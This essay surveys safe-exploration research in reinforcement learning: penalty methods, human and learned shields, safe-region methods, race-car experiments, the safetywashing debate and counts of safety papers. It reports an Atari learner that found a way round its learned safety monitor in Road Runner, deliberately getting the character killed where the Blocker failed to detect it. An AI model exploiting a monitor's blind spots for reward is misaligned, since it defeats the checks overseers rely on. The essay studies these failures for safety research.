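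In all of these experiments, safety came at the expense of performance, and more performance was lost on harder tasks. On the Point robot, the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 57% of PPO's reward while barely exceeding the safety limit. On the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned no reward, although plain PPO learned to walk and do the tasks. These figures are rough. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and trained each one three times per course, and they warned that better tuning might change the results.

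Giving up this much performance might make sense for a firm that has to meet a fixed legal limit, which is the case where Critch's threshold argument looked strongest. It would make little sense for a firm that competes on speed.

These experiments don't show how much harm the methods would prevent in a real building. Some of Safety Gym's hazards are intangible circles on the ground, and a step inside one adds a single point to the violation count, the same as a step spent touching a fragile vase. Real collisions range from a brush against a sleeve to a broken leg, so a robot with a lower count could still do more harm. The simulator also detects every violation. A warehouse would need sensors to do that, and if they miss a clipped heel, the penalty doesn't rise. People may also freeze or jump the wrong way when a robot comes at them, which simulated obstacles don't do.

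Later comparisons often provide less information about harm during learning. Benchmark studies run many algorithms on the same tasks, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many of these studies evaluate safe RL by the final policy's reward and cost. Such a study can help a firm choose a safer product, but it doesn't count the accidents that happen during training.

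### Shields and human intervention

A shield is a separate check that replaces a learner's action when it would be unsafe. The check can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a person at the controls. Unlike a penalty, a shield can prevent the first accident, but only if it detects the danger in time.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with a human and three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher substituted a safe action and the learner received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate those decisions, and it replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

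Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with oversight it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

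The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not encountered in training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A developer could therefore pay for the human hours once and then test several algorithms with the same Blocker.

#### Why the shield had to stay on

Saunders and colleagues also trained a learner that received heavy penalties for catastrophes but was no longer blocked from causing them once the human had left. It never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the learner forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone. While it avoided the zone, it received no new penalties there, and further training slowly eroded the avoidance until the paddle went back in.

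They checked this by counting how often the shielded learner still attempted a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. With both learning and randomness in its choices switched on, it did so about once in 80 games. When the researchers removed the randomness but left learning on, the rate rose to about once in 13 games. The attempts stopped only when they switched off both.

A robot that behaves safely at release may not stay safe if it keeps learning, because the training that improves its deliveries can also make it less cautious. On this evidence, the shield has to stay in place for as long as the robot keeps learning. The shielded learner was also safer than the one trained with penalties alone, scored much better and appeared to improve faster, but shielding required human labour.

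#### The game where blocking failed

Points are easier to score on Road Runner's first level than on its second, and a bird that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level. Learners often exploit this by getting the bird killed on purpose. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing so, and deaths were rare for most of the early training. After 16 million frames, however, the learner began moving the bird along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and leaving it there until the Coyote caught it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the bird looked different there than in the examples the Blocker was trained on, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

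The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but were not eliminated.

A learner that tries everything to earn reward will also try actions its shield fails to cover, if they bring reward. The timing is also worrying, because a developer who had tested the first version for 10 million frames would have seen a low death rate and might well have released it.

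#### The price in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames a person must watch to see one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about four and a half hours. But once the learner had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with a learner that careful would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

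So the safer the learner already is, the more work it takes to build a shield this way. The experiments also included only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. A human watching the gas turbine described earlier, by contrast, would have had to block the extra fuel several steps before anything looked wrong.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) says that in most systems where humans step in while physical robots learn, an operator still has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. Some of these systems store the corrections and learn from them. The paper describes takeovers as useful when exploration "becomes unsafe or unproductive", so an operator might step in to prevent a collision or to save time. It proposes a second learning system that decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand control back, with a human as backup. If this works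 well, training on real robots will need less labour, which is a commercial advantage whether or not accidents fall.

#### A shield that raised the score

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, report that a shield can improve performance by itself. Their method needs a rule that says, for every situation, which actions are safe. If the learner proposes an action $a_t$ that isn't, the shield carries out the nearest one that is:

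$$a_t^{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)}\lVert a'-a_t\rVert^2$$

The training calculations also exclude forbidden actions from estimates of how much reward a situation offers. Otherwise the learner would keep heading for rewards that the shield always blocks.

The experiments covered 26 Atari games, using recordings of earlier play and 100,000 steps of new play in each. Removing the method's shield lowered scores by 18% to 40% in the six games where this was tested. In a separate safety test on Seaquest, the median run with the shield lasted 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

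At face value, this is a direct gain in capability as well as safety. But the paper's example of a safety constraint in Atari is avoiding the loss of a life, which usually helps the score, so the constraint itself partly tells the agent how to play well. Keeping a warehouse robot away from people gives no similar help with deliveries. There are also problems in the reporting. The paper gives the full method's Seaquest score as 7,245 in one comparison and 3,062 in another, and two of its figure captions read only "ready to fill". None of the tests involved a physical machine, for which specifying the safe actions in every situation would be much of the work.

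### Regions that grow from a safe start

Because a person can't label every part of an unfamiliar place, another family of methods lets the learner work out for itself where it can safely go next. Many of these use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a margin of error for every point. The margin is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. The learner treats a place as safe only if the worst value within the margin is still acceptable.

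In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain the idea with a rover on Mars. The ground is a grid of cells, each with a safety score that the rover can measure only roughly and only where it stands. The rover starts within a small set of cells that the engineers know to be safe. They also give it an upper limit on how much the score can change from one cell to the next.

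Suppose the rover has established that its own cell scores at least 0.50, anything above 0.30 is safe, and the score changes by at most 0.08 per cell. A cell two steps away must score at least 0.34, so the rover can count it as safe without going there. A cell three steps away might score only 0.26, so the rover can't enter it yet.

The rover also excludes any cell that it couldn't both reach and leave safely, so that it doesn't get stuck. It then drives to the most uncertain cell at the edge of the safe region and measures again. The new measurements may let it add more cells to the region. Once the uncertainty is small throughout the region, the rover stops exploring and collects as much reward as it can there.

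This protects the rover at every step, with high probability, whereas the penalty methods limit only an average. The protection depends on the engineers being right about the starting cells, the effect of each move and the steepest possible change. If the ground can drop away faster than they assumed, the rover may drive off a ledge it had calculated to be safe. Ray and colleagues objected to treating safety as the ability to go back for a different reason: it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, such as a warehouse robot putting a bin on a lorry that then leaves.

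Gaussian processes also need a lot of computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Murali and colleagues replaced Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which updates just as quickly however much data has been collected.

They tested this in simulation on real Martian terrain data, using a 40-by-40 grid in which a sixth of the cells were too steep. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier Gaussian-process method. The new method had no violations, while the old one had one. The final policy's average reward was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the old method. The paper also reports 1,979 safe states for the new method and 674 for the old one, but the first figure needs caution because the grid has only 1,600 cells.

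The new method therefore did better on both safety and reward, and it would suit a machine with a small on-board computer. But on a smaller artificial grid, the two methods earned similar rewards and neither had a violation. The new method also needs more steps to explore, which doesn't matter in a simulation but means more driving and wear for a real rover.

#### From places to movements

Unlike the rover's moves, a fast car's moves on a slippery floor have effects that aren't known in advance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles this by generating many plausible models of how the machine moves. A new policy must stay within the cost limit, with a margin to spare, in every model. If at least one model is close to the truth, the policy should also be safe on the real machine.

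Suppose the cost limit is 25, and nine models predict a cost of 16 for a new policy while one predicts 31. The average is only 17.5, but the method rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit. As the machine gathers data, the models' predictions converge and the method can accept less cautious policies. Each new policy must also collect a minimum amount of information, and exploration ends when no safe policy can.

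Vignola and colleagues first tried their method on two simulated balancing tasks, five times each. It stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

They then tested a physical remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind some tyres. They measured the severity of collisions by the energy the car lost in them. In three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the acceptable limit throughout, while the average-only version lost more energy in collisions.

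Vignola and colleagues first trained the car on recordings of real driving, because no policy can count as safe without some prior knowledge. The comparison excludes any collisions during those recordings. Their proof of safety applies to a version built on Gaussian processes, but the car used a group of neural networks, so three trials, not the proof, support the hardware result.

According to Wendl and colleagues, older Gaussian-process methods have also succeeded on physical machines, but they can typically tune only a few settings at a time. That is enough to fine-tune a controller that already works, but not to learn a whole task.

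### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' own method gives control to a cautious policy whenever a run might exceed its cost limit. This handover explains how the robot stays safe, but not how it comes to outperform the cautious policy.

Most of the learning happens inside a model of the world that the system builds from its own experience. A simulated run ends wherever the real machine would have switched to the cautious policy, and the learner receives a deliberately low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. It can do better only by finding a route that earns more without triggering the switch. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, which leads the real machine to collect useful data. As the model improves, its cost estimates become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

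For the warehouse robot, the cautious policy might be to take the long way round the packing station. At first, the system can't rule out a collision on the short way, so it always turns back. After enough runs nearby, it can predict that the short way is safe at ten in the morning, when the packers are on their break.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the simulator that had produced the cautious policy. On each task, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and performed at least as well as every rival that stayed within the limit. In a further test, it learned to swing up and balance a pole from small black-and-white images alone.

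They also ran it on a race car that made 60 decisions a second, with three tyres between the car and its goal. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what critics describe, because a safety method produced a gain in capability. A developer takes a slow but safe policy from a simulator, lets it learn on a real machine, and gets a machine that performs twice as well within the same safety limit.

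A policy can also stay within a limit and still cause more accidents than before. Suppose the limit is 25 collisions per run, the cautious policy has 5, and the improved one has 20. Both meet the limit, even though collisions have quadrupled. Wendl and colleagues point out that their method can visit situations the cautious policy would avoid, which is how it finds better routes. Meeting the limit would not show whether their car collided more often than it would have under the cautious policy.

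Whether the method makes the world safer therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Wendl and colleagues compared it with two standard constrained-learning methods, which they say practitioners would typically use to improve a policy trained in a simulator. Neither guarantees safety during learning, so the new method should prevent accidents at a firm that would have used one of them on a real machine. But the experiment compared the method only with other learning algorithms, not with fencing off the machine or keeping the policy in the simulator.

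The physical evidence is also narrow. Both race-car experiments come from ETH Zurich, with several researchers in common and nearly the same task, and the worst possible outcome was a small car hitting a tyre. Both also divided the driving into runs that each began from a fresh start. Vignola and colleagues say that this in effect requires someone to reset the machine by hand, and both teams list learning without resets as future work. A robot that kept learning in a customer's warehouse would have to do so without resets, because nobody there would return it to its starting point after every delivery.

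## Safetywashing, and whether the charge fits safe exploration

Wendl and colleagues' race car ended up about twice as good at its task within the same safety limit, and the work that produced it counts as safety research. Critics call capability gains labeled as safety work *safetywashing*. If the term fits safe exploration, much of the field's apparent safety progress is ordinary product development.

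### One word, two accusations

In a short forum post titled *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in which firms make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. He wrote that the oil company Chevron spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve but many millions on television advertisements that feature it. His AI example was a new company that wanted to train neural networks to operate every kind of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good. A commenter on the post remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so the post may only have spread it.

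People now use "safetywashing" in two senses. The first concerns a firm's reputation. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) describes companies that mislead people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for them. A firm might start a safety team and feature it in publicity but give it little power. Vaintrob worried that this creates a false sense of security and weakens the incentive to improve, because a firm that already gets credit for safety has less reason to spend money on it.

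The other accusation concerns research results, and it doesn't require anyone to mislead on purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares Scholl's title, applies the word to techniques that pass for safety research but improve safety no more than they improve everything else. This can happen because a company wants to look responsible or a researcher wants a safety grant, but also because the work comes from a safety team and readers assume it must be about safety.

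Neither Scholl nor Vaintrob uses safe exploration as an example, and it would be an odd way to disguise an interest in deployment, since researchers in the field tend to open their papers by saying that they want learning systems used in the real world. A firm could still mislead customers by advertising a robot as "trained with safe-exploration methods", which sounds like a promise of safety but might mean only that the robot broke nothing during training. Checking that kind of accusation would require comparing the firm's advertising with its product. The accusation about research results is easier to study because it concerns published scores.

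### How Ren and colleagues tested it

Ren and colleagues' test starts by measuring capability. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, medical questions, common sense and similar skills. They did the same for 27 base models, the text predictors from which developers make chat models. They put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that easy and hard benchmarks were on the same scale.

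Next they reduced each row to one number. If $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,z_{ij},$$

where the squares of the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and the weights spread the models out as widely as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Benchmarks on which the models rise and fall together get the most weight. Among chat models, this single number accounted for 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks, and among base models for 78%. The weakest chat model scored −7.56 and the strongest 4.85.

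Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and compared the two orders. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. With four models and only the top two swapped, it is 0.8.

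Some results for the chat models follow. A positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

| Benchmark | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
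| Discrim-Eval | Treat social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist known tricks for extracting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful acts in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lack knowledge that helps with cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the top four rows correlate with general capability at least as strongly as those benchmarks do with each other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. Results were similar when they compared safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model.

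Ren and colleagues also argued that nobody should settle such matters by reasoning alone. One of their examples is the argument that self-driving cars are not widely used because they aren't robust enough, so research on robustness is research on capability. This bears directly on the case against safe exploration and is close to Critch's reasoning about release dates. When they measured robustness, the argument held for some kinds and failed for others. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted accuracy on naturally confusing ones almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but it did not predict resistance to deliberately altered pixels (−0.42).

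The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A weather forecaster is well *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks whenever a model becomes more accurate. The calibration term alone had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

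Ren and colleagues advised researchers to report the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark and to design benchmarks on which a model can't do better just by being more capable. They wrote that developers should claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved by more than general progress would explain. They had little faith in informal norms about how to use a benchmark. For instance, Google DeepMind reported scores on one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result, even though that part exists only as a comparison for the real test and had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

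### What later studies found

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its exact figures are out of date, but the general finding has partly held up. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Several groups of safety benchmarks, including those on ethics and bias, were again more strongly related to capability than to one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. Refusal reflected a trade-off rather than capability, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

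Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that share a scoring method, such as having a language model grade free-text answers, tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things. A high correlation can therefore come from the scoring method.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* These agents are a little closer to robots because they act through software tools. Across up to 22 models, general-knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers had 40 models, but greater capability did not guarantee better behavior in either sample.

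### Did anyone test safe exploration?

Ren and colleagues did not test safe exploration. They tested language and vision models, and said they left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as transparency and anomaly detection. Safe exploration had a benchmark, Safety Gym, from 2019, but its scores are for learning algorithms that control simulated robots, which can't be put in the same table of results as chat models.

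They already knew the subject. Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the paper, had earlier written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three others, two of whom had worked on the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. *Unsolved Problems* recommends teaching systems to "abide by constraints" and act cautiously, as one way to limit unintended consequences.

The benchmark in the 2024 study closest to safe exploration is MACHIAVELLI, which scores agents in text adventures on their achievements, power-seeking and ethical violations. More capable chat models committed more violations. But these models had finished training before they played, so the benchmark doesn't measure harm during learning. Using the study as evidence that safe exploration is safetywashing therefore requires extrapolating from chat models.

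### What the same test would need

Researchers can quickly score a chat model's general abilities, but a robot's controller usually learns one task from scratch, so the rows of the grid would have to be learning algorithms, each with its own settings. To get a capability score, researchers would train each algorithm on several tasks without obstacles. They would then train it on the same tasks with people and shelves in the way, using the same robot, number of steps and limit on violations, and record violations during and after training.

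A correlation across only a few algorithms can also mislead. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of the random seven-model samples they drew from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym study compared five algorithms. When they are ranked by reward and by how rarely they took unsafe steps in training, the correlation between the two rankings is exactly −1. If safe exploration were safetywashing, we would expect a positive correlation. This evidence is weak, both because there were only five algorithms and because the rewards were earned on cluttered courses. Going round an obstacle takes time, so a careful algorithm looks less skilled there than it would on an empty floor.

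In a hypothetical study, researchers measure the skill of five warehouse robots on an empty floor, then have them work among people.

| Robot | Deliveries per hour, empty floor | Collisions per 100 hours, among people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 40 |
| Standard | 20 | 30 |
| Advanced | 30 | 20 |
| Top model, with a larger neural network | 40 | 10 |
| Standard, with a safe-exploration method | 20 | 10 |

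In the first four rows, collisions fall steadily as skill rises, and the correlation between skill and safety is 1. Nobody has worked on safety in these cases; the more skilled robots just see and steer better. If the maker of the top model announced a safety breakthrough because collisions had dropped from 30 to 10, that would be safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense. The robot in the last row also has 10 collisions, but a robot with its skill would normally have 30, so its safety gain is 20 fewer collisions.

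Skill can be mistaken for caution during training too. Suppose a learner hits something twice an hour until it has learned to steer. An algorithm that learns in 100 hours causes 200 collisions, and one that learns in 50 hours causes 100, although it is no more careful in any given hour. A cautious algorithm might need 100 hours but collide only once every two hours, for a total of 50. To distinguish faster learning from caution, researchers would have to compare collision rates at equal levels of skill, not just total collisions.

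Collisions per delivery would be a poor measure for much the same reason as the Brier score. A robot that makes 20 deliveries and one collision every hour has one collision per 20 deliveries. If it doubles its speed and still has one collision an hour, the figure halves, but the packers are no safer. (They would be if the warehouse had a fixed number of bins to move and switched the robot off when it finished.)

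A count of violations alone has the opposite fault, because a robot that never moves scores perfectly, so the comparison needs both columns of the table. Wang and colleagues found a version of this fault in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

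### Objections to the test

A correlation across past models doesn't show that a benchmark measures only capability. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. The correlation can also depend heavily on which models are in the sample. For violations in *MACHIAVELLI*, it was −0.53 among chat models but 0.08 among base models.

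*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten models in ten languages, illustrates the problem more clearly. Better language ability seemed to go with greater safety, since the correlation between accuracy on a general test and the success rate of attacks was −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. Attacks succeeded less often in English than in Spanish (35% against 48%), but a small difference in language ability doesn't seem to be the reason. The analysis shows how easily a third factor can produce a correlation. It doesn't overturn the 2024 results, because subtracting each model's average also removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues set out to study.

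Ren and colleagues were fairly careful here. They wrote that a low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is good. This is right, since scores from coin tosses would also have a low correlation. They also advised rechecking the correlations whenever new training techniques are adopted. But they still describe a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes", which is more than a correlation can establish.

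Another objection is that a property can improve with capability and still prevent harm. If the top model avoids a packer, the packer is just as safe whether the cause was a safety method or a larger network. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* itself remarks that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because they assume a bridge will stand up. Scholl made a similar concession about greenwashing when he guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment a little, whatever the hotel's motive.

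Ren and colleagues answer that if a problem shrinks as models improve, safety researchers should leave it to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist. They add that greater capability need not lower total risk, because it also makes misuse more dangerous. Both points are reasonable, but both are consistent with the packer being better off. The advice also depends on progress arriving in time. That may be a safe assumption for a chat model, but a robot that learns on a real floor can hurt people before it gains the skill that would have protected them.

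Another limit of the test matters more to the charge of faster deployment. Its correlations across models bear on how much general progress helps with a safety problem, while critics of safe exploration mostly worry about how much work on the safety problem helps general progress. Hendrycks and a co-author distinguished these two questions in an earlier forum series on practical AI safety. To study the second, researchers would add a safety method to an otherwise unchanged robot and see whether it became better at its job. In the invented table, the standard robot makes 20 deliveries an hour with or without the method, but Wendl and colleagues' car did get better.

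### Faster deployment without safetywashing

That doesn't make the car an example of safetywashing, since Wendl and colleagues reported reward and cost separately and didn't present the higher reward as a safety gain. The term fits the Atari experiments with the *Guardian* shield better, because a more skilful player loses fewer lives and so would look safer without being more cautious. The charge remains unproven for the field as a whole, because none of these studies ran the test on learning robots.

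Even a clear verdict on whether safe exploration is safetywashing would not settle whether it brings release dates forward. Suppose the maker of the standard robot adds the safe-exploration method and truthfully tells customers that collisions have fallen from 30 to 10 at the same skill, which gets the robot into warehouses two years early. The maker has not passed off capability as safety, but Critch's complaint about lost time still applies in full. Now suppose the maker of the top model advertises its larger network as a safety breakthrough, but a battery shortage determines the launch date. The advertising is safetywashing, but it does not get the robot into warehouses any sooner.

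## Who publishes and cites safe-exploration research

If companies fielding products are the main users of safe-exploration research, as the critics claim, there should be signs of it in who writes, funds and cites the papers. Several groups have counted AI safety papers with questions like these in mind. Their counts suggest that the field is small and works mostly in simulation, but they provide much less evidence about who uses the results.

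### How large the field is

The most useful count comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They also followed references from 11 influential works, which brought the total to 2,783 candidate papers. After screening the abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383 and labelled each with the kinds of risk it addresses.

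Unsafe exploration received 54 labels, the fifth most among eight kinds of risk. Noisy or unusual data received the most, with 110. The paper gives unsafe exploration's share as 11.4%, which is its share of all 475 labels. Some papers received more than one label, so its share of the 383 papers is higher, at about 14%.

That figure could be too high, because the category also includes unintended behaviour caused by a badly specified reward, which isn't safe exploration in the usual sense. It could also be too low, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow use. That rule would probably have excluded a method for preventing destructive vibration in one model of gas turbine, along with much of the other work closest to a product.

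In an older count, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019, using data from 26 January 2020. They found few publications on safe exploration, but the number was growing. They attributed growth in this and several other safety topics mainly to near-term applications in transport, medicine, robotics and other areas. Topics with a longer horizon, such as ensuring that people can interrupt an AI system, received less attention. They also classed safe exploration under robustness, an area to which Critch gave one of his lowest marks.

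Juric and colleagues counted papers per year and did not test what caused the increase. They acknowledged that they had not read all the papers. Critics would expect the pattern they found, but it would also appear if researchers chose to work in areas where people were soon likely to be hurt, which are usually the areas where the technology is applied.

Their search also counted only papers that contained both "AI" and "safe exploration", so it would miss a paper on constrained policy optimisation that used neither phrase. But they searched every field of each record, which in Scopus includes the reference list, so a robotics paper could meet the "AI" requirement by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of the growth after 2016 may therefore reflect the popularity of that paper.

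The newest figures come from a 2026 classification of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, and classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. None of the 17 safety subdomains, which range from interpretability with 657 papers to AI welfare with two, has safe exploration in its name. Judging by the names alone, a paper like Wendl and colleagues' might fall under a safety subdomain such as safeguards, under the separate class for reliability, or under general capabilities. Filing safe exploration under capabilities would assume what the critics are trying to show.

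Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, used a far broader definition of safety. ETO had staff label articles as safety research or not, and trained a classifier on those labels. Using the classifier, ETO estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that about 45,000 English-language safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended up with 383 papers from a mostly overlapping period, so the estimated size of the field depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

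ETO's total includes no separate figure for safe exploration. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and doesn't give a separate figure for safe exploration either. The 54 papers from 2023 are the closest we have to a direct count.

### Mostly simulation

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the 383 papers by type of research. They put 86 under simulated agents and seven under real-world testing, and wrote that work on physical systems was limited despite its potential impact. The seven real-world papers included studies of robots that make contact with objects or work alongside people.

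Seven is probably an undercount. Each paper went into a single category, so one that proposed an algorithm and briefly tested it on a robot might well count as an algorithm paper. The rule against narrow applications would also have removed some hardware studies, and the search predates both ETH Zurich race-car experiments. Even so, a ratio of twelve to one is hard to explain by sorting rules alone.

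Kasirzadeh later wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk. But a concrete method can still run only in a simulator. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, for example, was working software that protected a paddle in Pong.

The two researchers also mapped which words appear together in titles and abstracts. Words about safe reinforcement learning clustered with mathematical concerns such as stability and constraint satisfaction, while words about developing and deploying AI among people fell into a different cluster. If most safe-exploration papers came from engineers preparing a launch, the two clusters should overlap more. This is weak evidence because a researcher writing for mathematicians may leave deployment out of the abstract but mention it on the first page, as many safe-exploration papers do.

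### Who writes the papers and who pays

Some of the best-known papers came from companies, though well-known papers are a poor sample of the field. Examples include Hans and colleagues' paper from Siemens and Ray and colleagues' from OpenAI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose the OpenAI paper, by citation count, as one of two representative works on unsafe exploration.

Companies appear to write a modest share of AI safety research as a whole. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the ten most prolific companies have 1,787 articles between them, about 3% of the roughly 56,000 implied by the published country shares. The real corporate share must be higher, because smaller firms also publish and some records lack an affiliation. Company work can also be highly cited. Microsoft's 326 articles average about 100 citations each, slightly more than the 90 for Carnegie Mellon, the university with the most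 articles.

Most of the ten are software or internet companies. Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and industrial equipment, is the only one whose main business is machinery, and it has 93 articles. Some of the others also have machines to protect, such as Amazon's warehouse robots and Baidu's driverless taxis.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists BMW and Honda alongside Bosch among the most prolific corporate publishers of research on autonomy, which in ETO's scheme includes self-driving vehicles and groups of cooperating machines. Neither carmaker is in the top ten for safety, where 76 articles were enough for tenth place. The two fields also differ by country.

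| English-language articles, 2019–2024 | AI safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 56,000 | About 23,000 |
| Share with US-affiliated authors | 21% | 18% |
| Share with China-affiliated authors | 12% | 19% |
| Growth, US-affiliated | 66% | 28% |
| Growth, China-affiliated | 365% | 268% |

The leading firms and countries are not quite the same in both columns, though one might expect them to be if safety research were mainly an input to autonomous machines. This counts only slightly against the critics. A Chinese carmaker can read an American paper for free, and most AI safety articles have nothing to do with machines that move. A carmaker's work on safe learning might also appear only in the autonomy column.

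A study of generative AI fits the critics' view a little better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compares five leading AI companies with six universities and finds that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the stages before deployment. A critic could say that companies study the problems that keep them from launching. But research before deployment can also reveal faults that delay a launch, and makers of generative models face different obstacles from robot manufacturers.

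There is even less evidence on funding. Vignola and colleagues, who built one of the two race-car systems, acknowledge support from NCCR Automation, a research centre that the Swiss National Science Foundation funds. That is public money, but the example is a single paper. The 2026 conference data cover safety research in general and don't separate out safe exploration. About 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on a list of those dedicated to AI safety, and 120 of these credited Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. The search missed some links, but most of the growth in safety papers still appears to come from researchers with no ties to the listed organisations and funders.

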